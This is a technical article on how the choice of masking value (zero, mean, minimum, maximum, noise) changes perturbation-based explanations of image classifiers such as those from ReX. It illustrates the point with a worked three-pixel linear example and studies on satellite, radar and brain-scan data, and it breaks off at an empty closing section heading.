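# The choice of masking value in perturbation-based explanations of image classifiers

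## Masking values and minimal explanations

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and outputs one class from a fixed list, such as "ibex" or "ocean liner", without giving reasons. Perturbation-based explanation is a way to investigate those reasons from outside, by covering part of the photograph, running the classifier again and checking the output. If the class stays the same with most of the photograph covered, the uncovered part was enough to produce it. Because a network needs a number at every position in its input, the covered positions must be filled with some value, usually zero, an average, a minimum or a maximum. This constant is the masking value, which much of the literature calls the baseline.

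In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched a photograph of an ibex for a small set of pixels that would keep EfficientNet-v2's classification as "ibex" with everything else masked. They ran the search with four masking values. Each search found a set of pixels for which the network still output "ibex", but none of the sets included any part of the animal.

The network may really rely on the ground that ibexes stand on, or the colour painted over the animal may have influenced the result. The four pictures alone are not enough to tell. Going further requires a precise account of what the search looks for and where it uses the masking value.

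### Images, masks and fills

A typical network in this literature takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), each with three numbers for red, green and blue. It returns a confidence for each class, and these confidences add up to 1. The class with the highest confidence is the classification, though that confidence need not be high. For example, ResNet50, a standard network with 1,000 classes, gives a top confidence of 0.48 for a plain photograph of a ladybird in the tutorial for the explanation tool ReX.

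A mask marks each pixel as kept or covered, and a fill is whatever replaces the covered pixels. The simplest fill is a masking value, which is one constant used for every covered pixel. Other fills include a blurred copy of the same photograph, noise, a patch from another image, or a patch produced by a generative model.

The practice goes back at least to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how a network's output changed with the square's position. This produced an early saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the output.

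Write x for the photograph, N(x) for its class, S for the set of kept pixels and b for the masking value. The masked image x(S, b) is then:

- the original value xᵢ at every pixel i in S
- the value b at every other pixel

For a colour image, b is three numbers, one per channel, which are often equal. The input to the network is the original photograph if S contains every pixel, and a plain rectangle of colour b if S is empty. For any other S, the input combines the photograph's pixels in S with the value b everywhere else, so the network never receives S alone.

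### Sufficient and minimal

The definition of an explanation that Chanchal and colleagues use comes from Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It rests on the theory of actual causality, a formal account of what it takes for one particular event to cause another, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. The idea is to start from the fully masked image, restore the pixels in S, and check whether the original class comes back. S is a minimal explanation of N(x) if it meets two conditions:

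1. Sufficiency: N(x(S, b)) = N(x).
2. Minimality: N(x(S′, b)) ≠ N(x) for every set S′ that is strictly smaller than S and lies inside it.

The masking value is in both lines. It is easy to miss in the original, because Chockler and colleagues write the masked image as the elementwise product of the photograph and a mask of ones and zeros, and that product has no b in it. Read literally, it puts a zero in every masked pixel. The surrounding text, though, allows any "predefined masking value". (Readers who go on to other papers should also check which way round the mask runs. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, write 1 for a masked pixel where the earlier paper writes 0.)

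A set of pixels S is therefore a minimal explanation only relative to a masking value b. If b changes, restoring S may no longer recover the class. Alternatively, restoring only part of S may be enough to recover it, in which case S is still sufficient but includes unnecessary pixels.

A set of pixels is a minimal explanation if it is enough to produce the classification and no smaller part of it is. It need not be the smallest such set, and a photograph can have several of different sizes. Chockler and colleagues extract four separate ones from a single picture of starfish. Removing one pixel at a time is not enough to check minimality, because adding pixels can lower the classifier's confidence. When Chockler and colleagues restored photographs from one dataset pixel by pixel, most important first, ResNet50's average confidence during the process was about 1.22 times its confidence in the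 complete photograph. Removing any single pixel from a set may therefore break the classification even though a much smaller subset would preserve it. They also prove that deciding whether a given set is a minimal explanation is co-NP-complete. No fast general method is known for such problems, so tools have to approximate.

The authors do not assume that the fully masked image has a different class from the photograph. If the two classes are the same, the empty set is the only explanation, since it is a subset of every other candidate. This is less unusual than it sounds, because a classifier of this kind cannot abstain. As Chanchal and colleagues point out, even a solid-colour picture gets some class, if only with low confidence. Every photograph with the same class as a rectangle of colour b therefore has an empty explanation, and a different b may change which class this is.

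One could try to avoid depending on the masking value b by requiring a set of pixels that yields the class whatever values the other pixels take. Chockler and colleagues consider this requirement but reject it, arguing that it gives much less intuitive results for images. Their definition fixes one setting for the masked pixels, so they call it a "single-context explanation".

### How ReX searches

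Chockler and colleagues built ReX to approximate these sets. It only submits images to the network and reads the class it returns, so it needs no access to the network's internals. It first ranks the pixels and then extracts an explanation from the ranking.

ReX starts the ranking by randomly cutting the photograph into four rectangles. Each rectangle can be kept or masked, which gives sixteen combinations. ReX skips the untouched photograph, whose class it already has, and the fully masked image, so the network classifies the other fourteen. It assigns the original class to only some of them.

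ReX uses these results to give each rectangle a score, called its responsibility. The paper defines this as 1/n, where n is the number of parts in the smallest explanation that contains the rectangle. If the top-left rectangle alone keeps the class, it scores 1. If the class needs both the top-left and bottom-left rectangles, each scores 0.5. A rectangle that belongs to no explanation scores 0. The paper's pseudocode instead uses the number of masked rectangles, which does not quite reproduce the paper's own example of 0.5 each, but either way the score depends on which masked images kept the class.

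ReX then refines a combination that kept the class by cutting its rectangles into four again and repeating the tests on the smaller pieces. If two rectangles keep the class only when both are present, it holds one at its original values while cutting up the other, then swaps them. By default, it refines only the smallest successful combination at each level. A branch ends when the pieces shrink below ten pixels or all four score the same.

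If the decisive pixels are in the exact middle of the photograph and a random cut runs through them, all four rectangles get the same score, so the scores don't help locate those pixels. ReX therefore repeats the whole procedure, by default from twenty random cuts, spreads each piece's score evenly over its pixels, and averages the results. In the paper's example, a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one round gives only a rough patch. After a hundred rounds, most of the responsibility is concentrated around the rear tyre.

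To extract an explanation, ReX masks the whole image and then restores pixels in descending order of responsibility, testing the network as it goes. It stops the first time the network outputs the original class, and the restored pixels are the explanation. The published algorithm restores one pixel per test, but ReX's *Configuration* page gives the software's default as ten.

The result is sufficient by construction, because the last test is the sufficiency condition. It may not be minimal, because a pixel added early can become redundant later and no step removes it. In practice the sets are still small, about 3 to 4% of the image on ResNet50. When the blank image already has the right class, the definition gives the empty set, but the algorithm restores a pixel before its first test, so it returns at least one pixel, and most likely a tiny, meaningless speck.

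### Where the masking value enters the search

Every image that ReX submits after the original photograph contains the masking value b. In the tutorial, ten rounds on the ladybird photograph took 1,106 masked images for the ranking alone, of which 343 kept the original class and the other 763 did not. Extraction then stopped at 0.28% of the image, which is 140 pixels, or fourteen batches of ten. The masking value was 0 throughout. A different value would have changed all 1,106 images, and the same 343 might not have kept the class.

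In the ranking stage the effect can build up, since early results decide where later tests happen. Suppose the top-left rectangle alone keeps the class with a grey mask, but only the bottom-right rectangle keeps it with a white mask. ReX then spends the rest of that round subdividing the top-left with the grey mask and the bottom-right with the white one. One changed result among the first fourteen is enough to cause this. Averaging over twenty random cuts reduces the variation due to the cuts, but the masking value b is the same in all twenty, so its effect stays in the average.

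Extraction also uses the masking value b. Two identical rankings can therefore produce different explanations, because the original class may return after 100 pixels are restored under one masking value and after 1,000 under another.

Explanations also vary for reasons unrelated to b. The front page of the ReX documentation reports an explanation for the same ladybird photograph that covers 0.04% of the image, or about 20 pixels, whereas the tutorial found one of 140. Both examples use ResNet50 and apparently a masking value of 0, so the difference probably comes from the number of rounds and the random cuts. A difference between two masking values on a single photograph, such as the ibex, may therefore partly reflect chance in the search, and isolating the effect of b takes many photographs.

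### Minimal explanations from LIME and Grad-CAM

Most explanation tools produce a saliency map but not a set of pixels that they have tested for sufficiency. LIME and Grad-CAM are two that recur in this literature. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, divides the image into segments, masks various subsets of them, and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the network's outputs. That model's weights are the segments' scores. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores each region without masking, by how strongly the last convolutional layer's activity there drives the network's output for the class in question.

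The extraction step in ReX requires only a ranking of pixels, so it works on a saliency map from any tool. Chockler and colleagues run it on the output of every tool they compare. Chanchal and colleagues do the same with LIME and Grad-CAM, restoring the highest-scoring pixels first and stopping when the classifier outputs the original class again.

The masking value b can therefore affect both the order of the pixels and the stopping point in ReX and LIME. A Grad-CAM map does not depend on b, so b can affect only the stopping point. Two Grad-CAM explanations of the same photograph under different masking values both start from the top of the same pixel ranking, so the larger contains the smaller, whereas two ReX explanations may have no pixels in common.

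### The confidence threshold

Sufficiency as defined above depends only on the top class. A masked image passes if "ibex" comes first, even when its confidence is tiny and the other 999 classes score almost as high. The ReX documentation warns that explanations often have very low confidence, and that a set of pixels that passes when the software submits images in batches of 64 sometimes fails when it submits them one at a time. Rounding differences in the arithmetic are enough to change the top class.

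The remedy is a confidence threshold, γ. The first condition then requires the masked image to get the original class with at least γ times the confidence on the photograph. For the ladybird, which has a confidence of 0.48, a γ of 0.9 means that extraction continues until the confidence reaches about 0.44. A γ of 0, the default in ReX, gives the plain definition. Chanchal and colleagues compute explanations at six values of γ from 0 to 0.9.

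For a given ranking, raising γ can only lengthen the explanation or leave it unchanged, because the stricter test can never pass before the looser one. Raising γ does not reduce the role of b, because the confidence compared with the threshold is still computed on an image masked with b.

### What "zero", "mean", "minimum" and "maximum" stand for

Of the four usual masking values, zero is 0 in every channel, but the mean, minimum and maximum depend on which pixel values they are computed from. They can be computed from all the values in the photograph, which gives a single number, or from each colour channel separately, which gives three. They can also be computed from the whole training set, in which case the masking value b is the same for every photograph. The minimum over a training set is effectively black, for example, while the minimum of one foggy landscape may be pale grey. Software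 adds further variants. The occlusion tool in MONAI, a medical imaging library, offers the mean of the image and the mean of a patch as separate options.

A further choice is whether b goes in before or after normalisation, and this one causes the most confusion. Networks seldom take raw colour values. According to the documentation of PyTorch, the software library behind most of these experiments, its networks trained on ImageNet (the standard collection of labelled photographs) expect values that someone has first scaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 and then normalised. For a raw value v in a given channel, the network receives

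z = (v/255 − μ) / σ

where μ is 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and σ is 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These are, roughly, the means and standard deviations of the ImageNet training images.

Setting z to 0 and solving for v gives 255μ, or RGB (124, 116, 104), a slightly warm mid-grey that is the average colour of ImageNet. Masking with zero after normalisation is therefore the same as masking with the dataset mean. Masking with zero before normalisation produces black, which reaches the network as roughly (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80). Two papers can both report "zero" and have used quite different colours.

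Masking all three channels with a normalised image's overall minimum or maximum can produce colours that no photograph can contain. If a photograph contains a pure black pixel, its minimum after normalisation is −2.12, from the red channel. This value is black in the red channel but below black in green and blue. Similarly, using the maximum in all three channels gives a colour brighter than white. Using a separate minimum or maximum for each channel avoids the problem.

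| What goes into the masked pixels | Network receives (R, G, B) | Equivalent colour, 0–255 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, before normalisation | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 | 0, 0, 0 (black) |
| Zero, after normalisation | 0, 0, 0 | 124, 116, 104 (grey) |
| White | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 | 255, 255, 255 |
| Single minimum after normalisation, photograph with a black pixel | −2.12, −2.12, −2.12 | 0, −5, −18 (impossible) |
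| Single maximum after normalisation, photograph with a white pixel | 2.64, 2.64, 2.64 | 278, 267, 255 (impossible) |

This applies only to ImageNet's normalisation constants. According to PyTorch, preprocessing has no standard form and can differ between model families and even between versions of one model's weights. For a network that takes values in the range 0–1 with no further normalisation, zero is black.

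ReX uses 0 by default and recommends it for images, and Kelly and colleagues also describe the tool's baseline as typically 0. According to the documentation, ReX applies the masking value after any normalisation, so the value corresponds to no fixed colour. The tutorial normalises with the ImageNet constants and then masks with 0, which produces the grey in the table's second row. The built-in "min" and "mean" options also refer to the normalised image, but the documentation does not specify whether each is one number or three.

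Users of ReX could mistake the colour of the masked region in two ways. First, ReX can save a picture of the explanation with the masked region in black, and the documentation's front page describes this picture as the image the model classified. That cannot be right in the tutorial's setup, where the network received grey. Second, ReX does the normalisation itself for models in the ONNX file format, but leaves the means and standard deviations unset unless the user supplies them. With those defaults it would only divide by 255, so a masking value of 0 would be black.

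For the ibex, Chanchal and colleagues used masking constants labelled Zero, Avg, Min and Max, which the paper does not define. They ran their searches with ReX on standard networks, so Zero is most likely the ImageNet grey and Avg some average of the individual photograph. If so, Zero and Avg would have been fairly similar greys for many photographs, while Min and Max would have been near the two ends of the range, or slightly beyond them if each is a single number.

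## Why zero, mean, minimum and maximum give different explanations

Masking a pixel replaces its value with the masking value b. The effect on the classifier depends on the difference between the two values, so the same pixel can be decisive under one masking value and irrelevant under another. A classifier with three pixels shows how this happens and, unlike a real network, is small enough to work through by hand.

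### A classifier with three pixels

Suppose that each pixel is a single brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and that the classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If the total, called the score, exceeds 1.7, the image belongs to class A, and otherwise to class B. Masking pixel i replaces wᵢxᵢ with wᵢb, so the score changes by

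wᵢ(b − xᵢ)

If xᵢ equals b, masking the pixel doesn't change the score, however large the weight is. If b is above xᵢ in one search and below it in another, masking the pixel raises the score in one and lowers it in the other.

Let the pixels be (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and the weights (2, 2, −4). The full image scores 1.8 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 2.4, which makes it class A. The four usual masking values are zero, the image minimum (0.1), the image mean (0.5) and the image maximum (0.9). The pixels are not normalised, so zero is black. Three pixels give eight possible sets to keep. For example, keeping only pixel 1 with b = 0.5 gives 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.8. In the table, an A marks every score above 1.7, and bold marks the minimal explanation in each column.

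| Pixels kept | b = 0 (zero) | b = 0.1 (minimum) | b = 0.5 (mean) | b = 0.9 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | **1.8 A** | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| {2} | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| {3} | −0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | **3.2 A** |
| {1, 2} | 2.8 A | **2.4 A** | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| {1, 3} | 1.4 | 1.6 | **2.4 A** | 3.2 A |
| {2, 3} | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 A |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2.4 A | 2.4 A | 2.4 A | 2.4 A |

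Each column has exactly one minimal explanation, and all four are different: {1} for zero, {1, 2} for the minimum, {1, 3} for the mean and {3} for the maximum. The explanations for zero and the maximum share no pixels, although the image and classifier are the same.

Most of this comes from pixel 3. Its weight is negative, so a dark value there favours class A, and its value of 0.1 is nearly black. On a black background, restoring pixel 3 brightens that spot slightly and lowers the score by 0.4. On a background of 0.9, restoring it darkens the spot a lot and raises the score by 3.2. Whether pixel 3 supports class A therefore depends on b, the brightness it is compared with.

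The minimal explanation also changes abruptly as b increases:

- below 0.05, it is {1}
- from 0.05 to 0.15, it is {1, 2}
- between 0.15 and 0.275, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both minimal explanations
- from 0.275 to 0.525, it is {1, 3}
- above 0.525, it is {3}

The image mean of 0.5 is just below one of these switches, so a slightly lighter grey of 0.53 would drop pixel 1 from the explanation. The explanation then stays the same all the way up to white. Two masking values that give the same explanation may lie in the same interval between switches, so their agreement is little evidence of what a third value would give.

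The number of minimal explanations also depends on b, since there are two in one interval and one everywhere else. This matters to researchers who use that number as a measurement. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) counts minimal explanations in ImageNet photographs for the network ResNet-101, using average, white, black and random fills. The network's accuracy was relatively low on photographs with only one or two explanations, whichever fill was used. Accuracy rose with the count most consistently under the average fill.

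### A fill can be neutral alone and still steer the result

In the top row of the table, every plain image scores 0 because the three weights add up to zero. The weights cancel only while all three pixels are masked. With pixel 1 restored, the weights of the other two add up to −2, so the mask contributes −2b to the score, which is 0 for black, −1.0 for the mean and −1.8 for the maximum. Equal scores on plain black, grey and white images therefore don't show that these colours are neutral fills.

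This limits what a test on blank images can show. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) notes that a black or grey patch looks empty to people but carries information for a network because of the images it was trained on. It suggests that an image would carry no semantic information for a network if the network's final layer gave null activations for it. Every constant passes this kind of test in the three-pixel classifier, yet the four usual ones still produce four different explanations. Requiring a null output on the blank image rules out some bad fills, but it doesn't establish how a fill behaves next to real pixels.

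No theory identifies a fill that does better in general. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that no baseline has a theoretical justification as non-informative and every proposal is a compromise. Its experiments use zeros or random noise, on the grounds that simple fills add little outside information. The three-pixel example casts some doubt on that reasoning, because its fills are constants, which are about as simple as a fill can be.

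### Objects in the colour of the mask

For any classifier, a minimal explanation never contains a pixel that already equals the masking value b, because masking that pixel leaves the image unchanged. If a sufficient set of pixels contains such a pixel, the set without it produces the same masked image. The smaller set is therefore also sufficient, so the original set is not minimal. In a colour photograph, this applies only to pixels that match b in all three channels.

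The best-known statement of the problem is about integrated gradients, a method that scores pixels without masking them one by one. The method starts from a baseline image, gradually changes it into the photograph, and records how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The score of pixel i is its average response multiplied by xᵢ − b. For a linear classifier, the response is always wᵢ, so the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − b). This is the masking effect from the three-pixel example with its sign reversed, and the single-pixel rows of the table give its values.

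*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies integrated gradients to Inception V4, a network trained on ImageNet. With a black baseline, the method gave no importance to the black parts of a killer whale. The paper describes the method as blind to the baseline colour. Any constant baseline has this defect, and an interactive figure in the article lets readers pick other colours and watch the blind region move.

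Their other example is medical. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of 0, the reading gets no importance because its difference from the baseline is zero.

This is how a baseline should work if its value never occurs as real content, because a baseline is meant to represent absence and, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge, nobody would want a method to mark absent features as important. The argument fails for the whale, because black represents absence and is also the animal's colour. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly complain that scores from zero baselines confuse a feature's importance to the model with its difference from zero. They conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that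 users should report the baseline along with the result.

When the masking value matches the object's colour, a minimal explanation can consist entirely of background. If a uniformly black object stands on a bright background and the masking value is black, restoring only the background reproduces the complete photograph, because the masked pixels are the same colour as the object. The background alone is then a sufficient set, and a search could return part of it as the explanation, with the masked pixels forming the object's silhouette.

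ReX could also make the opposite error. Its explanations are only approximately minimal, so they can include pixels that equal b, which contribute nothing to the result.

The searches by Chanchal and colleagues missed the ibex under all four masking values. The animal can't match all four in colour, so similarity between its colour and the masking value does not explain every miss.

### Black and white

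A black mask understates the importance of dark regions such as shadows, dark fur and night scenes, as well as exactly black objects, and overstates the importance of bright areas. This is because the effect of masking a pixel in the linear model is proportional to its distance from the masking value b. A white mask does the reverse, understating the importance of snow, paper and overcast skies.

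ImageNet's average colour is closer to black than to white, so masking with white changes a typical pixel more than masking with black does. In the blue channel, the change is nearly 50% larger.

The asymmetry is much larger in datasets with a standard background. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the empty background has the value 0 and the strokes are close to 255. Masking with 0 erases strokes but leaves the background unchanged, while masking with 255 gives the background the colour of the strokes.

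Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, ran into this while testing their explanation tool, ABELE, against six others. They masked the pixels that each tool ranked lowest and counted how often the class survived, using black (0), grey (127) and white (255). The results were as follows:

- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ABELE did best with all three colours.
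- On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of grey-scale pictures of clothes, it was among the best with grey and white but only level with the others with black.
- On MNIST it was again among the best with grey and white, but did poorly with black.

Guidotti and colleagues attribute the differences to both the masking colour and the tools' differing definitions of a saliency map, and the experiment can't separate the two. But on MNIST, changing only the colour changed the order of the tools, and the colour that matches the background gave a different order from the others.

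### Mean grey

Of all constants, the mean of an image changes that image least. If m is the mean of the pixels and σ² their variance, masking everything with b changes the pixels by an average squared amount of

σ² + (b − m)²

which is smallest when b equals m. In the three-pixel image this comes to about 0.11 for the mean, 0.27 for the minimum or maximum, and 0.36 for zero.

Whether a small change is good depends on what the mask is for. A small change keeps the masked image closer to the original, which should make erratic outputs less likely, but it also removes less information. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that a pixel already close to the average hardly changes when the average replaces it, so its information may remain. This problem is greatest in low-contrast regions. If every pixel in a patch of fog is within 0.05 of the mean, replacing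 one with the mean changes a linear score by at most 0.05 times that pixel's weight. Even if a grey seal in that fog were the whole reason for the classification, mean masking would attribute very little to it.

The dataset mean can be far from the mean of a particular photograph. A mid-grey patch is almost invisible in a picture of pavement but stands out in one of a ski slope or a night sky. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean baseline lies on or near the range of the training data but can still be highly atypical, since for ImageNet it is a uniform grey image.

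Which baseline scores best can depend on the explanation method. For integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet18, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a DiffID score of 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with a per-channel mean and 0.304 with a blurred copy. DiffID is based on inserting and deleting pixels in ranked order, and higher is better. For the paper's own variant of the method, the order reversed: zero scored 0.345, the mean 0.325 and the blur 0.314. These numbers therefore don't support a general preference for any of the three baselines. The choice also mattered much less for the paper's variant than for standard integrated gradients.

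### The image's own minimum and maximum

Unlike a fixed colour, the image minimum and maximum depend on the photograph, including parts that the classifier ignores. In the example, a fourth pixel with value 0 and weight 0 would contribute nothing to any score, but it would lower the image minimum from 0.1 to 0 and change the minimal explanation from {1, 2} to {1}. A dead pixel or a dark speck in a corner can have the same effect in a real photograph. The mean is less sensitive. The extra pixel would lower it from 0.5 to 0.375, which leaves the explanation at {1, 3}, and a single speck would hardly change the mean of an image with 50,176 pixels.

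A masking value that varies between images also makes their explanations hard to compare. If someone photographs the same scene once in sunshine and once in haze, the minimum might be nearly black in one photograph and pale grey in the other. One explanation would then measure the effect of masking with near-black and the other the effect of masking with pale grey, even if the network treated the scene identically both times.

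In a linear classifier of grey-scale images, explanations from the image minimum and the image maximum can never share a pixel, which is why {1, 2} and {3} do not overlap. A minimal explanation contains only pixels that raise the score when restored, because dropping any other pixel would not change the class. With the minimum as the mask, restoring a pixel can only make it brighter, so it raises the score only if the pixel's weight is positive. With the maximum, restoring a pixel can only make it darker, so it raises the score only if the weight is negative. The same holds for masking with black and masking with white.

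This rule doesn't hold for deep networks, because the effect of brightening a pixel depends on the pixels around it, and the three values of each pixel in a colour image can have opposite effects on the output. But the tendency should persist wherever a network responds to brightness itself. Masking with the minimum tests the effect of darkening parts of the image, while masking with the maximum tests the effect of brightening them.

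### The edges of a flat patch

The analysis so far treats each masked pixel separately. This is enough for a linear model, because the pixels' effects add up. But image classifiers also contain many units that respond to contrast between neighbouring pixels, and a mask creates contrast along its border.

Masking only one of two neighbouring pixels can create an edge that was not in the photograph, and the edge's strength depends on the masking value b. For example, a unit that computes the absolute difference between the two pixels, |x₁ − x₂|, outputs 0 in a patch of clear sky where both are 0.6. Masking both pixels leaves the output at 0 for any b. Masking only one raises it to 0.6 for black (b = 0), 0.4 for white (b = 1) and 0.1 for grey (b = 0.5). ReX masks rectangles, so the edges it creates are straight and meet at right angles, like those of windows, screens and boxes.

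*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) separates two effects of masking, removing patterns that the network was using and introducing new ones. Masking should do only the first. When single positions are masked, mean and zero baselines both introduce new patterns by adding visible dots to the image. The paper proposes a ratio that falls when existing patterns disappear and rises when new ones appear, and applies it to images cut into a grid of 8 by 8 cells with some cells masked. Filling the masked cells from a model of their probable contents did better than some of the simpler fills, and a method that learns its baseline values did best.

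Masking should remove the content of an area without adding a border around it, but these two requirements conflict when the masking value b is a constant. The border disappears when b matches the area's surroundings, but if the area itself is the same colour, masking removes nothing. A value far from the local colours removes more but creates a stronger edge. No single constant can avoid both problems across a photograph with bright and dark regions, because a value that blends into one region stands out in another.

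### When the constant has no physical meaning

In scientific and medical images, each number is a measurement, so a masking value can correspond to a real substance or to nothing that exists. Chanchal and colleagues warn that if the masking value is meaningful for the model and dataset, the results may not reflect how the model classified the original input.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined this for satellite and aerial images, where studies often mask with zero. In one example, a network labelled an aerial photograph "agricultural land" with a confidence of 0.90. When they covered a rectangle of the photograph, including some of the farmland, with black, the confidence rose to 0.99. Occlusion, the method they were testing, scores a region by how much the confidence falls when it is masked, so it would give this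 rectangle a score of −0.09 and treat it as evidence against farmland. With most of the photograph black, the confidence was still 0.38.

Klotz and colleagues take these outputs as a sign of how unpredictable a network becomes on inputs unlike its training data. They also point out that farmland can fill most of an aerial image, so a patch of any colour that covers part of it leaves plenty of evidence visible. That would explain why the confidence did not fall, but not why it rose. The black rectangle may have resembled a dark field or covered something that had been lowering the confidence. The example uses only one photograph and one masking value, and repeating it with grey or green would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

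The objection to a zero mask is stronger for instruments that record more than visible light. In a thermal band, a value of zero has no physical meaning, and in the near-infrared some radiation is always present, so a mask of zero in the original units gives the network a surface that no satellite could observe. If each band has first been normalised by its mean, zero is the band's average, which in a thermal image is an ordinary temperature. The network then receives a plausible surface and may well assign it to a class.

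Researchers disagree about whether a masking value should be physically plausible. In *3D ReX*, Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025) chose zero partly because they considered it implausible. They extended ReX to three-dimensional brain scans and applied it to a network that distinguishes stroke patients from healthy people, using scans from 1,236 participants. They argue that because they insert the zero after preprocessing, it doesn't generally mean black, and the network is unlikely to associate it with any physical part of the brain.

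They compared it with two plausible fills:

- Zero gave explanations that lay close to the stroke lesion or overlapped it.
- Patches from a healthy person's scan pointed to a different region, away from the lesion.
- The mean intensity across stroke patients gave no interpretable explanation at all.

An explanation is supposed to show what the network uses, which may not be the lesion, so matching where doctors know the lesion to be does not prove that zero is the better choice. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the healthy-scan result could reflect a more complex set of regions behind the classification. They describe their evaluation as small and say the finding needs confirmation. Their zero may also have carried some meaning. They had removed the skull from the scans and scaled the intensities to run from 0 to 1, so zero was the darkest value available, and probably that of the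 empty space around the brain.

### When the constant looks like one of the classes

A masking value can coincide with what the network is trying to detect, as in radar images of floods. A radar satellite sends out a beam and measures how much of it returns. Smooth water reflects most of the beam away from the satellite, so it appears dark, and the minimum of a radar image usually falls in the range of water. Masking dry land with the minimum, a routine choice for photographs, therefore makes the land look like water.

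Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) measured the consequences in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*. They trained a U-Net, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, to separate water from background. They used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from Sen1Floods11, a collection of scenes from eleven floods around the world. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

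To explain a prediction, they replaced one patch of 32 by 32 pixels at a time and recorded the average fall in the probability of water across the area that the network had labelled as water. They left the patch itself out of that average, so a patch counts only through its influence on the rest of the scene. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction, and a negative score means that it interfered. They repeated this with five kinds of fill:

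- the minimum of each channel of the image
- the mean of the image's background pixels
- a random constant, drawn from a distribution fitted to the pixels just around the patch
- a random patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in shuffled order

They then sorted the images into five groups based on the amount of water, its shape, and how relevance was distributed in an initial set of maps.

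#### How far the fills agreed

With the channel minimum, nearly everything came out as supporting the prediction, and dry land scored higher than water in all five groups. Both results fit the mechanism above. On land, the fill inserts a dark, water-like patch that contrasts strongly with its surroundings and disturbs the prediction elsewhere. Over water, the new value is often close to the old one, and the scores tended towards zero. Schlegel and Hänsch explain the water scores somewhat differently, saying that the minimum is too extreme to represent the variety of real water and suppresses useful cues.

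The background mean, the local constant and the patch from another image produced broadly similar maps because they inserted nearly the same content. Most of the dataset is background, so a random constant or patch usually resembles background, and averaging over repeated draws brings the maps close to those from the background mean. The similarity of the maps is therefore limited evidence that the choice of fill doesn't matter.

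Under these three fills, water interfered with the prediction in the group of images with the most water, and supported it in the group with wide rivers and large fragments of water. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were formed partly by the relevance of water under the background mean.

A comparison within one group avoids that problem. For the images with wide rivers, filling with the background mean gave water positive scores and land negative ones, while shuffling the pixels reversed the signs. The network and the images were the same, so the contradiction comes from the fills, which in effect test different properties of the same patch. Shuffling keeps all the brightness values and destroys only their arrangement. This barely changes the middle of a lake but changes a shoreline a lot, and the maps produced by shuffling concentrated on boundaries.

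Schlegel and Hänsch judged agreement by eye and from plots of relevance against distance to the water's edge, so there is no single coefficient to quote.

#### Which maps matched the network's behaviour

For each map, they also replaced patches in order of relevance, most relevant first, and used the Dice score to track how well the predicted water still matched the labels. The score is 1 for perfect overlap and 0 for none. If the patches a map ranks highest are the ones the network depends on, the score should fall sharply early on, leaving a small area under the curve. After removing cloudy scenes, they had 44 test images.

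The maps from the channel minimum did badly. The Dice score stayed close to 0.8 while the patches ranked most important were replaced, and the area under the curve was typically above 0.7. The score collapsed only when the replacement reached the water, which happened after about 60% of the patches in the images with the most water and after 85 to 95% in two of the groups with little water.

The background mean and the two fills that resemble it gave mixed results. In three of the groups their maps ranked land first, and the area was again around 0.6 to 0.7. In the other two they ranked water first, and the Dice score fell to about 0.3 after 30% of the patches in one group and after only 10% in the other. Shuffling gave an area near 0.7 in the two groups with the most water and near 0.3 in the other three, but Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that some of those good results are coincidental. In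 scenes with small fragments of water, a shuffled patch mixes water with land, so a map can highlight the water even though the network was reacting to the broken boundary.

No fill was best throughout, but maps that ranked water above land did well more consistently, whichever fill had produced them. For this network and dataset, that is a strong argument against using the channel minimum, which ranked land first in every group.

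Schlegel and Hänsch's test also needed a fill for the deleted patches, and they first tried adding Gaussian noise, a common choice. The network then consistently classified the noisy regions as water, one of its two classes, whatever they had been before, and it no longer detected the real water reliably. Noise was therefore not a neutral fill for this network, even though it matches no object and, unlike a constant, has no single colour.

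They switched to replacing water with the image's average background value, and background with its average water value. This forces a change of class, which suits a task with only two classes. However, the test then erases water with the same constant that the background-mean maps had used, which may have given those maps some advantage over the others.

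## The measured effect on the size, position and robustness of explanations

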